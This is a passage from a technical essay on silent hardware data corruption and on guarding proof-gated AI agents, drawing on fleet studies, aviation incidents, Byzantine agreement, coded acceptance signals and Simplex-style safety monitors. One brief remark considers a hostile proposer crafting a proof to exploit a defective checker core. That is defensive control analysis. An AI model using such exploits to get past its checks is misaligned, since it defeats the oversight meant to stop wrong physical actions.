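In one of Alibaba's cases, the safeguard itself went wrong. A storage program kept reporting that customers' data did not match its checksums. Engineers worked for weeks before finding that the data was fine and a defective processor was miscalculating the checksums. The program had falsely rejected good data, but no data was lost.

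### Wear in consumer chips

In 2024 many owners of Intel's 13th- and 14th-generation desktop processors, which include Raptor Lake, reported that their computers had become unstable. Games often crashed while decompressing data, sometimes with a misleading message that video memory had run out. Decompression is a sensitive test of a processor because one wrong value can make the rest of the data impossible to decode.

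Intel traced the problem to a circuit in each core that distributes the clock signal. High voltage and heat aged this circuit, and the core then needed a higher minimum voltage to work correctly. Intel's microcode, the low-level software inside the processor, had contributed by requesting too much voltage. The company corrected the microcode and extended the warranty by two years, but no update could repair a chip that had already aged.

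These chips worked when they were new, so they would have passed a test at purchase. The aging also had a common cause, so two computers with the same chip model, microcode and workload could wear out at about the same time. Anyone who runs a check on both therefore can't safely assume that their errors are independent.

### Searching a fleet for bad processors

Defects can appear at any age in a processor, so large companies keep testing processors after installation. Meta's paper *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (2022) compares two ways to do this. Meta also published a summary with detailed figures.

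Offline tests run while a machine is out of service for maintenance. Each test can last minutes and put the processor through unusual conditions. But a machine gets such a test only about once every 180 days, so a core that goes bad the day after a test could corrupt data for six months. These tests also miss some faults that depend on particular data or on switching between kinds of work.

In-production testing runs tests alongside the machine's normal work. Each test takes a few hundred milliseconds or less and uses different data. Meta ran about 2.5 billion of these tests a month. They miss some defects because they are too short and put too little stress on the hardware.

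In-production and offline testing could both find the same 70% of the defects. In-production testing found them in about 15 days, while offline testing took about six months. Only offline tests found another 23%, and only in-production tests found the remaining 7%.

These percentages leave out every defect that both methods missed. Biologists who count fish face the same problem, and they estimate the total by catching fish twice and counting how many appear in both catches. If Meta's two methods were independent, the same calculation would put the number missed at about 23 × 7 / 70, or 2.3 for every 100 found. The true number is likely to be higher because the methods are probably not independent, since a defect that is hard to trigger is hard for both to find.

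Google's Spanner database finds defective processors through its normal operation. It handles more than a billion queries a second and keeps copies of its data in several places. Bacon (2022) reports in *Detection and Prevention of Silent Data Corruption in an Exabyte-scale Database System* that Spanner detects or prevents silent corruption from hardware errors several times a week. This is roughly one detected event per hundred trillion queries.

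The engineers first noticed crashes that had nothing in common except the machine. A software bug usually shows up on many machines, so repeated failures on one machine, and especially on one core, suggest bad hardware. A failed checksum and an operating-system crash nine months earlier can together be enough to judge a machine faulty. Ordinary repair procedures often found nothing wrong, and the machines went back into service, so the engineers called them recidivists.

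Bacon gives a simple model of how many undetected wrong results one bad chip causes before its removal:

undetected wrong results = K × (E / D) × (Q / H)

K is the number of detected faults that engineers need before they remove the chip. E is the fraction of faults that cause an undetected error in Spanner, and D is the fraction that cause a detectable one. Q is the share of time the chip spends running Spanner, and H is the share it spends running any program that can report errors.

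For example, suppose engineers remove a chip after two detected faults, D is ten times E, and H is twice Q. The chip causes 2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.1 undetected errors on average, or one for every ten bad chips. The chip's fault rate does not appear in the formula, because a chip that fails ten times as often is caught ten times as soon. The exception is a chip that fails so rarely that it reaches retirement first. Bacon therefore asks manufacturers to reduce the number of bad chips rather than how often each one errs.

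In 2022 Bacon still considered software bugs a bigger danger to Spanner than hardware errors. The two problems also make each other worse. Engineers who have spent days on a crash caused by hardware investigate the next strange crash less eagerly, and some serious software bugs reached users because someone had blamed an early sign of them on hardware.

### Accelerators for AI

Much of the newest evidence concerns graphics processors (GPUs) and similar chips that train AI models. A large training job runs on thousands of them for weeks or months, so even rare defects show up.

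*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that monitored 35 million GPU-hours of language-model training at ByteDance. Training already does some calculations twice, and the system compares short fingerprints of the two results. It also adds checksums to a sample of the matrix multiplications. The system slowed training by less than 1%.

The system detected 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, or one per 1.9 million GPU-hours. At that rate, 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days. Only three incidents caused a visible failure in training. Every incident could be reproduced on the GPU where it occurred, so none looked like an isolated particle strike. The system missed at least one faulty GPU, whose errors occurred in a part of the model that it didn't check.

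Reproducing a fault could take many attempts. On one faulty GPU, the researchers trained a small model 50 times with identical settings, and only one run went wrong. Another GPU passed every diagnostic test after a restart, then failed again a month later. The manufacturer's diagnostics caught only two of eight machines with known faults. All eight had passed an earlier round of stress tests, so their faults were harder to detect than average.

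One of the eight had a memory fault. A single bit of a stored number changed before the program read it back, and the error-correcting (ECC) memory reported no error. ECC should correct single-bit errors, so the protection itself may have been faulty.

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 23 defective GPUs, also from ByteDance, in *SDCs in the Wild*. Only 25% of the defects appeared in tests before the chips entered service. Another 25% appeared within two months and 10% within six months, while 40% took around a year. Errors usually became more frequent after the first one. The manufacturer's analysis suggested that sustained heavy use had gradually changed the electrical resistance of some circuits. These percentages are rough because the sample is small, but 25% is far below the share at Alibaba, where more than 90% of defective processors failed before entering service.

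Some GPUs gave wrong results only for inputs within a certain range. When Zheng and colleagues added code to record intermediate results, two of the GPUs made fewer errors, probably because the extra code changed the timing. They found that standard synthetic tests missed more than 60% of defective GPUs. They had more success when they repeated the exact job that had gone wrong and compared the result with a healthy GPU's.

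Lei and colleagues also cite figures from other companies. During a training run on 16,000 GPUs, Meta had a hardware failure about every 2.78 hours and attributed 1.4% of these failures to silent corruption in a GPU. That is about one every eight days, or one per 3.2 million GPU-hours. Google sees such an event every one to two weeks in its clusters of TPUs, its own AI chips. Meta's figure covers only corruption that led to a failure, whereas most of the incidents that Lei and colleagues detected caused none, so Meta's rate and theirs are less similar than they look.

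Many errors go unnoticed in training because it tolerates noise. When Zheng and colleagues changed a tenth of the values in a model's calculations by up to 10%, the loss, a measure of the model's prediction errors, at first changed by less than 5%. For *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma, Pei and colleagues trained models on defective machines that Amazon had removed from service. The errors in individual steps were mostly small, but the models ended up with different weights from those trained on healthy machines, and the loss sometimes jumped.

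### A search for primes that checks every result twice

None of these workloads closely resembles proof checking, in which every step must be exactly right. The Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search comes closer. Since 1996 its volunteers have used their own computers to look for primes of the form 2ᵖ − 1. For most of that time they used the Lucas–Lehmer test, which starts with 4 and repeatedly squares the number, subtracts 2, and keeps the remainder after division by 2ᵖ − 1. If the result is 0 after p − 2 rounds, 2ᵖ − 1 is prime.

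For p = 5, the divisor is 31 and the sequence is 4, 14, 8, 0. Because it ends in 0, 31 is prime. For p = 50 million, the test takes almost 50 million rounds, each with a number of up to 50 million bits. One flipped bit in any round makes the results of all later rounds wrong.

A wrong result almost always looks like an ordinary "not prime", because a corrupted number is very unlikely to end at exactly 0, so an error can hide a prime but will hardly ever create a false one. To find such errors, the project repeated each test, usually years later and on another computer, and compared the last 64 bits of the two results. The second run also started from a shifted version of the number, so that a software bug would be unlikely to produce the same mistake twice.

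The project puts the historical error rate at about 1.5% for tests that reported no serious problem while running, and about 50% for tests that reported one. The program can detect some errors because its multiplication method should always give values very close to whole numbers.

If a typical test took two weeks, an error rate of 1.5% would correspond to about 45,000 FIT, or 900 times the 50 FIT used in earlier examples. This rate covers wrong results from all hardware causes in a long exact calculation, on machines that had given no serious warning. But many of the machines were home computers without error-correcting memory, and some owners ran them faster than their rated speed. The test also works a processor so hard that people use the same program to check whether a computer is stable. A well-maintained server should have a much lower error rate.

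The project later found a cheaper safeguard. Its newer test starts with 3 and only squares, and in 2017 Robert Gerbicz devised a check for calculations of this kind. Take p = 7, so that all arithmetic is modulo 127. The sequence begins

3, 9, 81, 84, 71

The program keeps a running product of every second value, working modulo 127. The product of 3 and 81 is 116, and multiplying by 71 gives 108. Squaring 3 twice gives 81, and squaring 81 twice gives 71, so squaring 116 twice and multiplying by 3 must also give 108, and it does. If a bit flip changes 84, the square of 81, to 85, the next value is 113 instead of 71, and the product is 27. The check still gives 108, so the program detects the error and returns to an earlier saved state.

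In practice the program might use every thousandth value and run the check once per million squarings. That takes about 2,000 extra multiplications, or 0.2% more work. Since 2020, volunteers' computers have also been able to produce a certificate that another computer can verify in a small fraction of the original time, so a full second run is no longer necessary. Both methods rely on the whole calculation being repeated squaring. A proof checker performs many kinds of steps, so it would need a more general method, such as the encoded records of Babai and colleagues.

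### Comparing the records

The studies count different things, so their rates cannot go on a single scale.

| Record | Machines and period | How errors came to light | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schroeder and colleagues | Google servers, 2.5 years | Memory error records | About 8% of modules with errors per year |
| Beigi and colleagues | Servers with DDR4 from two manufacturers | Memory error records | 72 and 96 faults per billion chip-hours |
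| Govindaraju and colleagues | Google servers, period not published | Investigation of incidents, and tests | A few defective cores per several thousand machines |
| Meta, 2021 | Hundreds of thousands of machines | Investigation of incidents, then tests | Hundreds of defective processors |
| Wang and colleagues | Over a million Alibaba processors, 32 months | Four stages of testing | 3.61 defective processors per 10,000 |
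| Bacon | Google machines running Spanner | Crashes, checksums and comparison of copies | Several events a week |
| Lei and colleagues | ByteDance GPUs, 35 million GPU-hours | Comparison of repeated calculations, and checksums | 18 incidents on 13 GPUs |
| Mersenne prime search | Volunteers' computers, since 1996 | Repetition of every test | About 1.5% of tests wrong without a serious warning |

Only the prime search repeated every calculation, so only its figure comes close to counting all the wrong results. The other figures are lower limits. Wang and colleagues found some defective processors that their 633 test programs could not detect, and corruption continued to occur in Alibaba's services despite the testing.

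Companies also withhold figures. Google and Meta gave only orders of magnitude for defective processors, and Wang and colleagues suspect this was for business reasons. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that the failure rate of Meta's training on AMD's MI350X accelerators has more than halved from its peak, partly because engineers dealt with silent corruption, but it gives neither the peak nor the current rate. A circulating figure of one silent-corruption fault per thousand accelerators comes from ZenML's summary of Meta's research, which doesn't give the period covered, so readers can't convert it into an hourly rate.

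Defect rates differ greatly between processor designs, even when the same people test them in the same way. The nine designs in Alibaba's fleet ranged from 0.08 to 9.3 defective processors per 10,000, a factor of more than a hundred, and newer designs were no better than older ones. Wang and colleagues did not name the designs, so a buyer cannot use the study to choose one with a low defect rate.

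## From an accepted proof to a physical act

A wrong result in a database or a search for primes stays inside a computer, but a proof-gated agent's wrong result may move a physical object. A message, a receiving circuit, and a motor or valve come between the checker's acceptance of a proof and the movement, and the checker controls none of them. Few industries publish much about how such equipment fails, but aviation is an exception because government agencies investigate serious incidents and release their findings. In two cases, flight-control computers pushed an aircraft's nose down without a command to do so, and people suspected a particle strike in both.

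### Qantas flight 72

On October 7, 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when its computers suddenly commanded the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people aboard were injured, and a milder dive followed almost three minutes later.

ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report by Australia's transport safety investigators, traces both dives to one of the aircraft's three air data units. Among other things, these units supply the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If it is too large, the wing stalls, so the flight-control computers lower the nose when they detect a high value. The faulty unit began to mix brief false values, or spikes, with correct ones. The other two worked normally throughout the flight.

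The computers therefore had two good readings out of three. For most measurements they used the median, which one bad reading cannot move far. For the angle of attack, however, the positions of the sensors caused aerodynamic problems, so the computers averaged the first two readings and used the third only for comparison. The dive came about in three steps:

1. A spike made one reading differ sharply from the others. The computers ignored it and used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds.
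2. At the end of the 1.2 seconds, the computers accepted the next readings as valid.
3. A second spike was present at that moment, so it went into the average.

In the first dive, the second spike of 50.6° produced an average of 26°, so the other sensor in the average was reading only a degree or two. Using the median instead of the average would have kept the result low.

Airbus told the investigators it had assumed that the method could cope with any problem in a single unit. The investigators found no sign that the specification or the safety assessment formally stated this. Engineers had tested the failures they expected, and nobody had seen repeated spikes before. A formal proof would have needed the assumption as its fault hypothesis, for example that one unit may send any values at any time. That proof would have failed at the end of the 1.2 seconds. ATSB similarly concludes that a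 systematic study of all input values, especially at transitions between modes, would probably have exposed the problem.

The cause of the spikes is less certain. The unit's processor probably attached the value of one measurement to the label of another, so that an altitude could be sent as an angle, for example. The unit ran its range checks before this step, and most of the false values were within the permitted range anyway. The investigators considered a software bug, interference, heat and vibration unlikely. They had "insufficient evidence" to decide whether a particle strike was the trigger, and testing the units at a suitable facility was not practicable.

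This type of failure had occurred three times in 128 million hours of operation, or about 23 failures per billion hours (23 FIT). Two of the three occurred in the same unit, out of more than 8,000 in service. If every unit had been equally likely to fail, the chance of two failures occurring in the same unit would have been about one in 2,700. The investigators concluded that a rare trigger had probably combined with a slight hardware weakness in a few units. So even if a particle triggered the failure, it may have done so only because the unit was unusually vulnerable.

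One dive-causing failure in 28 million flight hours is a rate of 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which was also within the range of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ that the certification guidance allowed for a failure of this severity. But a single event is weak evidence about a rate, and at 95% confidence the true rate could have been as high as 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, above that range.

### The A320 recall of 2025

On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down in smooth air at 35,000 feet. It lost about 100 feet of altitude, and there were 22 minor injuries, according to preliminary findings from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reproduced by the independent site NTSB Reports (2025). The autopilot stayed on and corrected the dive after four or five seconds.

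Four weeks later, Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025) told airlines to restore the previous software version in the aircraft's two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs) before the next flight. The order covered about 6,000 aircraft. According to the alert, solar flares could affect one type of ELAC when it ran software version L104, and in the worst case the elevators could move far enough to overload the aircraft's structure. Earlier versions did not have this weakness.

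The A320 has two ELACs. AirlineGeeks' *A320’s Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025) also lists three computers for the spoilers and elevators and two more that assist them, and says the system rearranges itself if one fails. No official finding explains why this redundancy did not prevent the dive, but there are two clues. Airbus had airlines change both ELACs, so the backup could have the same weakness as the computer it was backing up. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a preliminary notice from the French investigators at the BEA, places the dive "likely" during a switch from one ELAC to the other. If so, the redundancy failed during a transition, as it had on the Qantas flight.

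New software can make a computer more vulnerable to bit flips even when the hardware stays the same. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, describes how the landing-gear software of the Airbus A380 kept three copies of each critical value, one of them with every bit inverted. If a flip changed one copy, the program restored it from the others. Daniels suspects that L104 added functions without such copies and without a cross-check by another computer, but calls this a guess. A proof that assumes perfect memory would not reveal such an omission.

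The evidence for a particle strike is weaker than headlines about the recall suggested. Airbus (2025) said its analysis had revealed that intense solar radiation "may corrupt" flight-control data. But researchers at the University of Surrey, quoted in Astronomy's *Did solar radiation ground 6,000 planes?*, found normal radiation levels for that altitude on the day. Clive Dyer, a radiation expert at the same university, suggests in *Struck by a cosmic ray* that a particle from outside the solar system was responsible. *Single Event Upset*, from the Belgian space-weather centre STCE, calls a particle strike the most likely trigger. If ordinary cosmic rays can cause the fault, the aircraft were at risk every day, and warnings of solar storms would have helped little.

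Regulators have been more cautious. *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which the European aviation regulator EASA issued in July, lists an ELAC malfunction as a "possible contributing factor" and does not mention radiation. A separate EASA notice states that a software update introduced the weakness and that it appeared on the JetBlue flight. The NTSB's preliminary text also lists the software's design as a possible factor, and the NTSB investigation was still open when Daniels wrote in May 2026. Airbus has identified a vulnerability, but no investigator has shown that a particle struck this computer.

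### SIFT and the division between proof and probability

Airbus's engineers had only assumed that the A330 could tolerate any fault in one unit. In the 1970s, researchers at SRI International set out to prove such a property for SIFT, an experimental aircraft computer they designed for NASA. In *SIFT*, Wensley, Lamport and colleagues (1978) give its target as fewer than 10⁻⁹ failures per hour on ten-hour flights. That is less than one FIT for the whole computer, or an average of less than one failure in 114,000 years of operation.

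SIFT ran each critical task on several ordinary processors. Every processor that needed a result collected the copies and took its own majority vote, so the system did not depend on a single voter. If one processor kept disagreeing with the others, the software moved its tasks to other processors.

The researchers divided the argument for SIFT's reliability into two parts. One was a proof that the system behaves correctly, whatever its faulty processors do, as long as it is in a "safe" state, in which enough processors are working to outvote the faulty ones. *Formal Specification and Mechanical Verification of SIFT* (Melliar-Smith and Schwartz, 1982) reports carrying this proof from the most abstract description of the system down to the Pascal programs of its operating software.

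A probability model covered the chance of leaving the safe states. Suppose three processors run a task, each fails 10⁻⁴ times per hour, and SIFT needs one second to replace a faulty one. First failures then occur 3 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour. The chance that one of the other two fails during the next second is 2 × 10⁻⁴ / 3,600. Multiplying these gives

3 × 10⁻⁴ × 5.6 × 10⁻⁸ ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ dangerous double failures per hour

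If replacement took a minute, the rate would be 10⁻⁹, the entire allowance. The system could also run out of spares. With six processors, the chance that fewer than three still work after ten hours is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹.

It can be proved that the system works correctly if faults stay within the fault hypothesis. The claim that real faults will stay within it depends on measured failure rates and on the processors failing independently. The probability that they will is called assumption coverage.

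### Why three units may not be enough

A majority vote works only if the non-faulty processors start from the same data. Suppose a faulty unit reads a sensor and sends 1 to one processor and 0 to another. Both processors then calculate correctly but get different answers. SIFT's designers therefore had to make sure the processors agreed on their inputs first.

Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, worked out when units can reach agreement even if some are faulty. They required all working units to settle on the same value, which must be the value the sender sent if the sender is working. Faults in which a unit sends conflicting information are now called Byzantine, after a later paper by the same researchers about generals who must agree on a plan although some are traitors.

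Take three units, where A sends a value to B and C, and then B and C tell each other what they received. Consider three cases:

- A works and sends 1 to both. C is faulty and tells B that it received 0. B has a 1 from A and a 0 from C, and must choose 1.
- A works and sends 0 to both. B is faulty and tells C that it received 1. C has a 0 from A and a 1 from B, and must choose 0.
- A is faulty. It sends 1 to B and 0 to C, which both report honestly.

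When A is faulty, B has the same information as when C is faulty, so it chooses 1. C has the same information as when B is faulty, so it chooses 0. The two working units disagree, and more rounds of messages do not help.

If there is a fourth unit, D, then B, C and D can each take the majority of the three values they have. If A is faulty and sends 1, 1 and 0, all three end up with two 1s and one 0, and choose 1. If D is faulty instead and A sends 1, B and C each have a 1 from A, a 1 from each other and an arbitrary value from D, so both choose 1.

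In general, tolerating f faulty units takes at least 3f + 1 units, so four units can tolerate one fault and seven can tolerate two. If 3f units were enough, three computers could each imitate f of them and solve the three-unit problem, which is impossible. Fewer units are enough if every message carries a signature that other units cannot forge. If B then saw a 1 and a 0 that both carried A's signature, it would know that A was faulty.

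Driscoll, Hall and colleagues (2003), in *Byzantine Fault Tolerance, from Theory to Reality*, explain how ordinary electronics produce such faults without malice. A damaged circuit may put out a voltage halfway between 0 and 1, which one receiver reads as 0 and another as 1. A message can also arrive slightly late, so that one receiver accepts it and another rejects it. When experimenters bombarded a chip in a vehicle network with heavy ions, it sent such borderline messages, and the healthy units disagreed about whether the messages were valid.

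Checksums do not always catch a fault that makes receivers read the same signal differently. Suppose a message consists of one data bit and one copy of it, and a fault leaves both at half voltage. One receiver may read 00 and the other 11, and both readings pass the check because the two bits match. Driscoll and colleagues show that the same thing can happen with the stronger checksums that real networks use.

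### An acceptance signal that a single flip cannot produce

The simplest way for a checker to report its verdict is with one bit, where 1 means "accept". One flip then turns a rejection into an act. A longer signal is safer. For example, the actuator's circuit might recognize only two patterns:

- accept: 10110010
- reject: 01001101

The circuit treats anything other than the acceptance and rejection patterns as a fault and starts the fallback action. Turning one pattern into the other takes eight bit flips, so if bits flip independently with probability p, the chance of turning a rejection into an acceptance falls from p to p⁸. A broken wire that reads as all 0s or all 1s is four flips away from both patterns. The A380's inverted copies use the same principle. Pont (2025), in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, notes that a single inverted copy is enough to detect a corrupted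 value.

But a longer signal does not help if a single instruction writes the whole accept pattern. A wrong jump to that instruction, or one reversed branch, produces all eight correct bits at once. The signal should depend on every step of the check.

*Vital Coded Microprocessor Principles and Application for Various Transit Systems* (Forin, 1989) describes a train-control computer that detects errors by storing every number in a coded form. Suppose the program multiplies each number by 97 and adds a small signature, which is 5 for x and 11 for y. If x = 3 and y = 4, it stores 296 and 399. Their sum, 695, leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 97, which matches the sum of the signatures. If the program adds x twice by mistake, the remainder is 10. If one bit of the sum flips, the sum changes by a power of two, which is never a multiple of 97, so the remainder always changes.

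A random error still has about a one in 97 chance of leaving the right remainder, so real systems use much larger numbers. A separate circuit compares the final signature with the value engineers calculated in advance and withholds permission to move if they differ. If the Qantas unit had coded each measurement before labeling it, the same method could have exposed its false values, because an altitude labeled as an angle would have had the wrong signature.

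A proof checker could build up its acceptance signal in a similar way, though its many branches would make this harder than it is for simple arithmetic. The signal should also include a fingerprint of the approved action and a number that changes each time. Otherwise a fault could attach a genuine acceptance to a different action, or reuse an old acceptance.

### Acting unbidden, not acting and acting wrongly

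An actuator can act without a command, fail to act on a command, or carry out a command incorrectly, such as by opening a valve halfway instead of fully. On Qantas flight 72, the elevators moved without a command from the crew and then did not respond to the captain's control stick for about two seconds. A good acceptance signal protects mainly against acts without a command. It can't prevent a jammed motor, and a strict signal makes failures to act more common because one flipped bit can invalidate a valid command.

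Adding a second channel involves the same trade-off. The table assumes that on a given occasion each channel has a 10⁻⁴ chance of commanding an act wrongly and a 10⁻³ chance of missing a command, independently of the others. It also assumes that the mechanism that combines the channels works perfectly.

| Arrangement | Chance of an unbidden act | Chance of not acting |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ |
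| Either of two channels can act | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Both channels must agree | 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻³ |
| Two of three channels must agree | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |

If the main danger is that the motor runs without a command, it should run only when both channels agree. Designers can arrange this without a voting circuit by putting two switches in series in the motor's power line and having each channel control one. No single gate can then start the motor, so the design avoids the limit von Neumann identified for voting machines, which can be no more reliable than their last gate.

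A switch can also fail when its contacts weld together. The motor still starts and stops normally because the other switch opens and closes the circuit, so nobody notices that the system has lost its protection. If contacts weld at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, the chance that a given switch has welded reaches about 1% after 10,000 hours. A daily test that opens each switch separately keeps that chance below 2.4 × 10⁻⁵.

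The 10⁻⁸ in the table also depends on the channels failing independently, and two computers of the same design may not. Under Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's principle, an agent should want evidence about the circuits driving its motors. That includes every channel and whatever joins them.

The right response when the channels disagree depends on the machine. Engineers often fit a valve with a spring that moves it to a chosen position if power fails. A fuel valve usually needs to close, but a valve for cooling water may need to open. Even "do nothing" is ambiguous, because a robot arm holding a heavy object can freeze, go limp and drop the object, or lower it slowly.

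An aircraft's controls cannot safely stop working at any point in flight, so its designers include enough redundancy to keep control after a fault, not just to detect it. A proof-gated agent in charge of such a machine needs a working controller as its fallback action, ready before the agent's first proposal fails.

### A simple monitor with a safe controller

*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) describes such an arrangement, called Simplex. A complex controller runs the machine while a simple monitor watches the machine's physical state. The monitor switches control to a simpler, trusted controller if the machine is about to reach a state from which that controller could not recover. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example, where a secondary controller based on the older 747's control laws backs up a more advanced one.

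Consider a vehicle moving toward a wall at speed v. The safe controller just brakes, which slows the vehicle by 5 meters per second every second. It needs a distance of

v² / (2 × 5)

to stop, or 40 meters at 20 meters per second. The monitor checks the speed and distance ten times a second. Switching at 40 meters would be too late, because the complex controller might accelerate until the next check. If the vehicle can gain 2 meters per second every second, it could travel 2.01 meters in that time and reach 20.2 meters per second. It would then need another 40.8 meters to stop. So the monitor must take over if the distance is less than about 42.8 meters.

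This rule is simple enough to prove correct, and the proof does not depend on the complex controller. The monitor therefore protects the vehicle even if the agent's proof checker wrongly accepts a proof. It protects against both software bugs and hardware faults, provided that the monitor and the safe controller have their own processor, power supply and access to the brakes. If they shared a processor with the complex controller, a defective core could disable all three.

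The monitor also needs accurate measurements. If the speed reading may be wrong by half a meter per second and the distance by one meter, the limit rises to about 45.9 meters. No reasonable margin covers a sensor that reports arbitrary values. On Qantas flight 72, a false reading triggered a safeguard meant to override other commands before the wing stalled, and it pushed the plane's nose down. Designers therefore have to consider what happens if a safe controller takes over when nothing is wrong. Sudden full braking that would prevent a collision with a wall may cause a rear-end collision on a busy road.

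## How to bound the chance that a checker or actuator misbehaves

A separate monitor limits the damage that a wrong command can do, but designers still need to know how often to expect one. They can list the ways in which a wrong act can come about and add up the probabilities. Take a proof-gated agent over some fixed period, such as a day, and count an act as wrong if the agent carries it out without a valid proof for it. If the checker's software has no bugs, a wrong act means that the checker accepted an invalid proof, the actuator departed from its command, or the hardware failed in a way the designers had not allowed for. Hence

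P(wrong act) ≤ m·q + a + c

Here m is the number of invalid proofs the checker examines during the period, q is the chance that it accepts a given one, and a is the chance that the actuator departs from its command. The variable c is the chance that the fault hypothesis fails, meaning that faults occur in a number or of a kind that the analysis left out.

The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. The bound therefore holds even if the events tend to happen together, as they might when a failing power supply disrupts both the checker and a motor. Valid proofs don't count toward m, because accepting one is not a mistake. Bugs in the checker would need a separate term.

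### Assumption coverage

Engineers can calculate q and a only for faults that somebody has described, and c has to cover the rest. It measures the gap in assumption coverage, an idea that David Powell set out in 1992. Powell (2004), in *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality*, points out that coverage sets an upper limit on dependability. Apart from cases where the assumption fails and the system works anyway,

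P(system works) = P(system works if the assumption holds) × P(assumption holds)

A proof can bring the first factor up to 1, and c is the amount by which the second falls short of 1.

A weaker assumption covers more faults but usually requires more equipment. If a failing computer always crashes, meaning it goes silent, k + 1 computers can tolerate k failures. If it may do anything, including sending conflicting messages, tolerating k failures takes 3k + 1 computers, as SIFT's designers found. In Powell's example, each computer lasts five years on average and a mission takes ten hours. The table shows the chance that a mission fails, where p is the share of failures that are crashes.

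| Design | p = 0.99 | p = 0.9999 | p = 0.999999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One computer | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Two, tolerating one crash | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Three, tolerating two crashes | 7 × 10⁻⁶ | 7 × 10⁻⁸ | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Four, tolerating any one failure | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Seven, tolerating any two failures | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

If 1% of failures are not crashes, three computers do worse than two, because the third might also fail without crashing. Four computers that tolerate any single failure do much better. But if only one failure in a million is not a crash, the two computers do better than the four. The weakest assumption is therefore not always the safest, and a designer has to estimate the fraction of failures that are not crashes to choose between them.

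Latronico, Miner and Koopman (2004) did this kind of calculation for a real proof in *Quantifying the reliability of proven SPIDER group membership service guarantees*. SPIDER is a fault-tolerant communication system for aircraft and spacecraft, and its group membership service lets the working parts agree on which parts are working. The proofs assume a maximum number of faults. Across 12,600 possible configurations, the chance of exceeding that number within an hour ranged from less than 10⁻¹¹ to more than 10⁻³, so the same guarantee is over 100 million times more likely to lapse in some configurations than in others.

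### A million invalid proofs

As an illustration, if a proposer submitted a million invalid proofs and the checker spent 0.1 seconds on each, checking them all would take about 28 hours on one core.

Suppose soft errors occur at a rate of 10,000 FIT, or 10⁻⁵ per hour. The chance of one during a 0.1-second check is 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. Suppose also that 10% of these faults are unmasked, and that 0.1% of the unmasked ones turn a rejection into an acceptance. Then

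q = 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 0.1 × 0.001 ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁴

and a million invalid proofs give a total chance of about 3 × 10⁻⁸.

Defective cores are a much bigger danger in this example. Suppose one machine in 1,000 is defective, and a defective machine wrongly accepts one invalid proof in a million. Over a million proofs, a defective machine has a 63% chance of accepting at least one. The agent's overall chance of a false acceptance is therefore

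0.001 × 0.63 ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁴

or about 20,000 times the chance from soft errors. One in 1,000 is a cautious figure for the share of defective machines. Alibaba found 3.61 defective processors in 10,000 and caught most of them before they entered service. Nobody has measured how often a defective core accepts an invalid proof, so one in a million is a guess. If the true figure were one in a billion, the total would be about 10⁻⁶, still more than 30 times the chance from soft errors.

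The simple formula m·q is less accurate here. Averaged over all machines, q is 0.001 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹, so m·q is 10⁻³. This bound is valid but keeps growing with m, while the true chance can never exceed 0.001, the chance that the machine is defective. A proposer that knew about the defect might reach that limit with a single proof written to exploit it. For a hostile proposer, designers should therefore use the share of defective machines and ignore the 10⁻⁶ factor.

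### Checking twice, and common causes

Suppose the agent acts only if two checks accept the same proof. Running both on one core nearly eliminates false acceptances caused by soft errors, because an unlikely error would have to strike both checks. It helps little if the core is defective, because the core will probably repeat its mistake when it runs the same instructions on the same data. If it does so nine times out of ten, the chance of a false acceptance falls only from 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ to 5.9 × 10⁻⁴.

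A second machine helps far more. If defects are independent, the chance that both machines are defective is one in a million. If both are defective but their defects are unrelated, the chance that they both accept a given invalid proof is 10⁻¹². For a million invalid proofs, the chance that they both accept at least one is then at most 10⁶ × 10⁻¹² = 10⁻⁶. Multiplying this by the one-in-a-million chance that both machines are defective gives an overall bound of 10⁻¹².

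Two real machines are unlikely to be this independent. In a common-cause failure, a single cause defeats several supposedly independent copies. Suppose that in 1% of the cases where one machine wrongly accepts a proof, the cause also makes the other machine accept it. The chance that both accept it is then about 6 × 10⁻⁶, and the second machine reduces the risk by a factor of 100 instead of 600 million. In general, if a share β of failures has a common cause, a second machine can't reduce the risk by more than a factor of 1/β, and a third machine exposed to the same cause doesn't reduce it further.

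| Arrangement | False acceptance from soft errors | From defective cores |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Two checks on one core | Below 10⁻²¹ | 6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Two independent machines | Below 10⁻²¹ | 10⁻¹² |
| Two machines, 1% common cause for defects | Below 10⁻²¹ | 6 × 10⁻⁶ |

(The table assumes that whatever compares the two verdicts works perfectly.)

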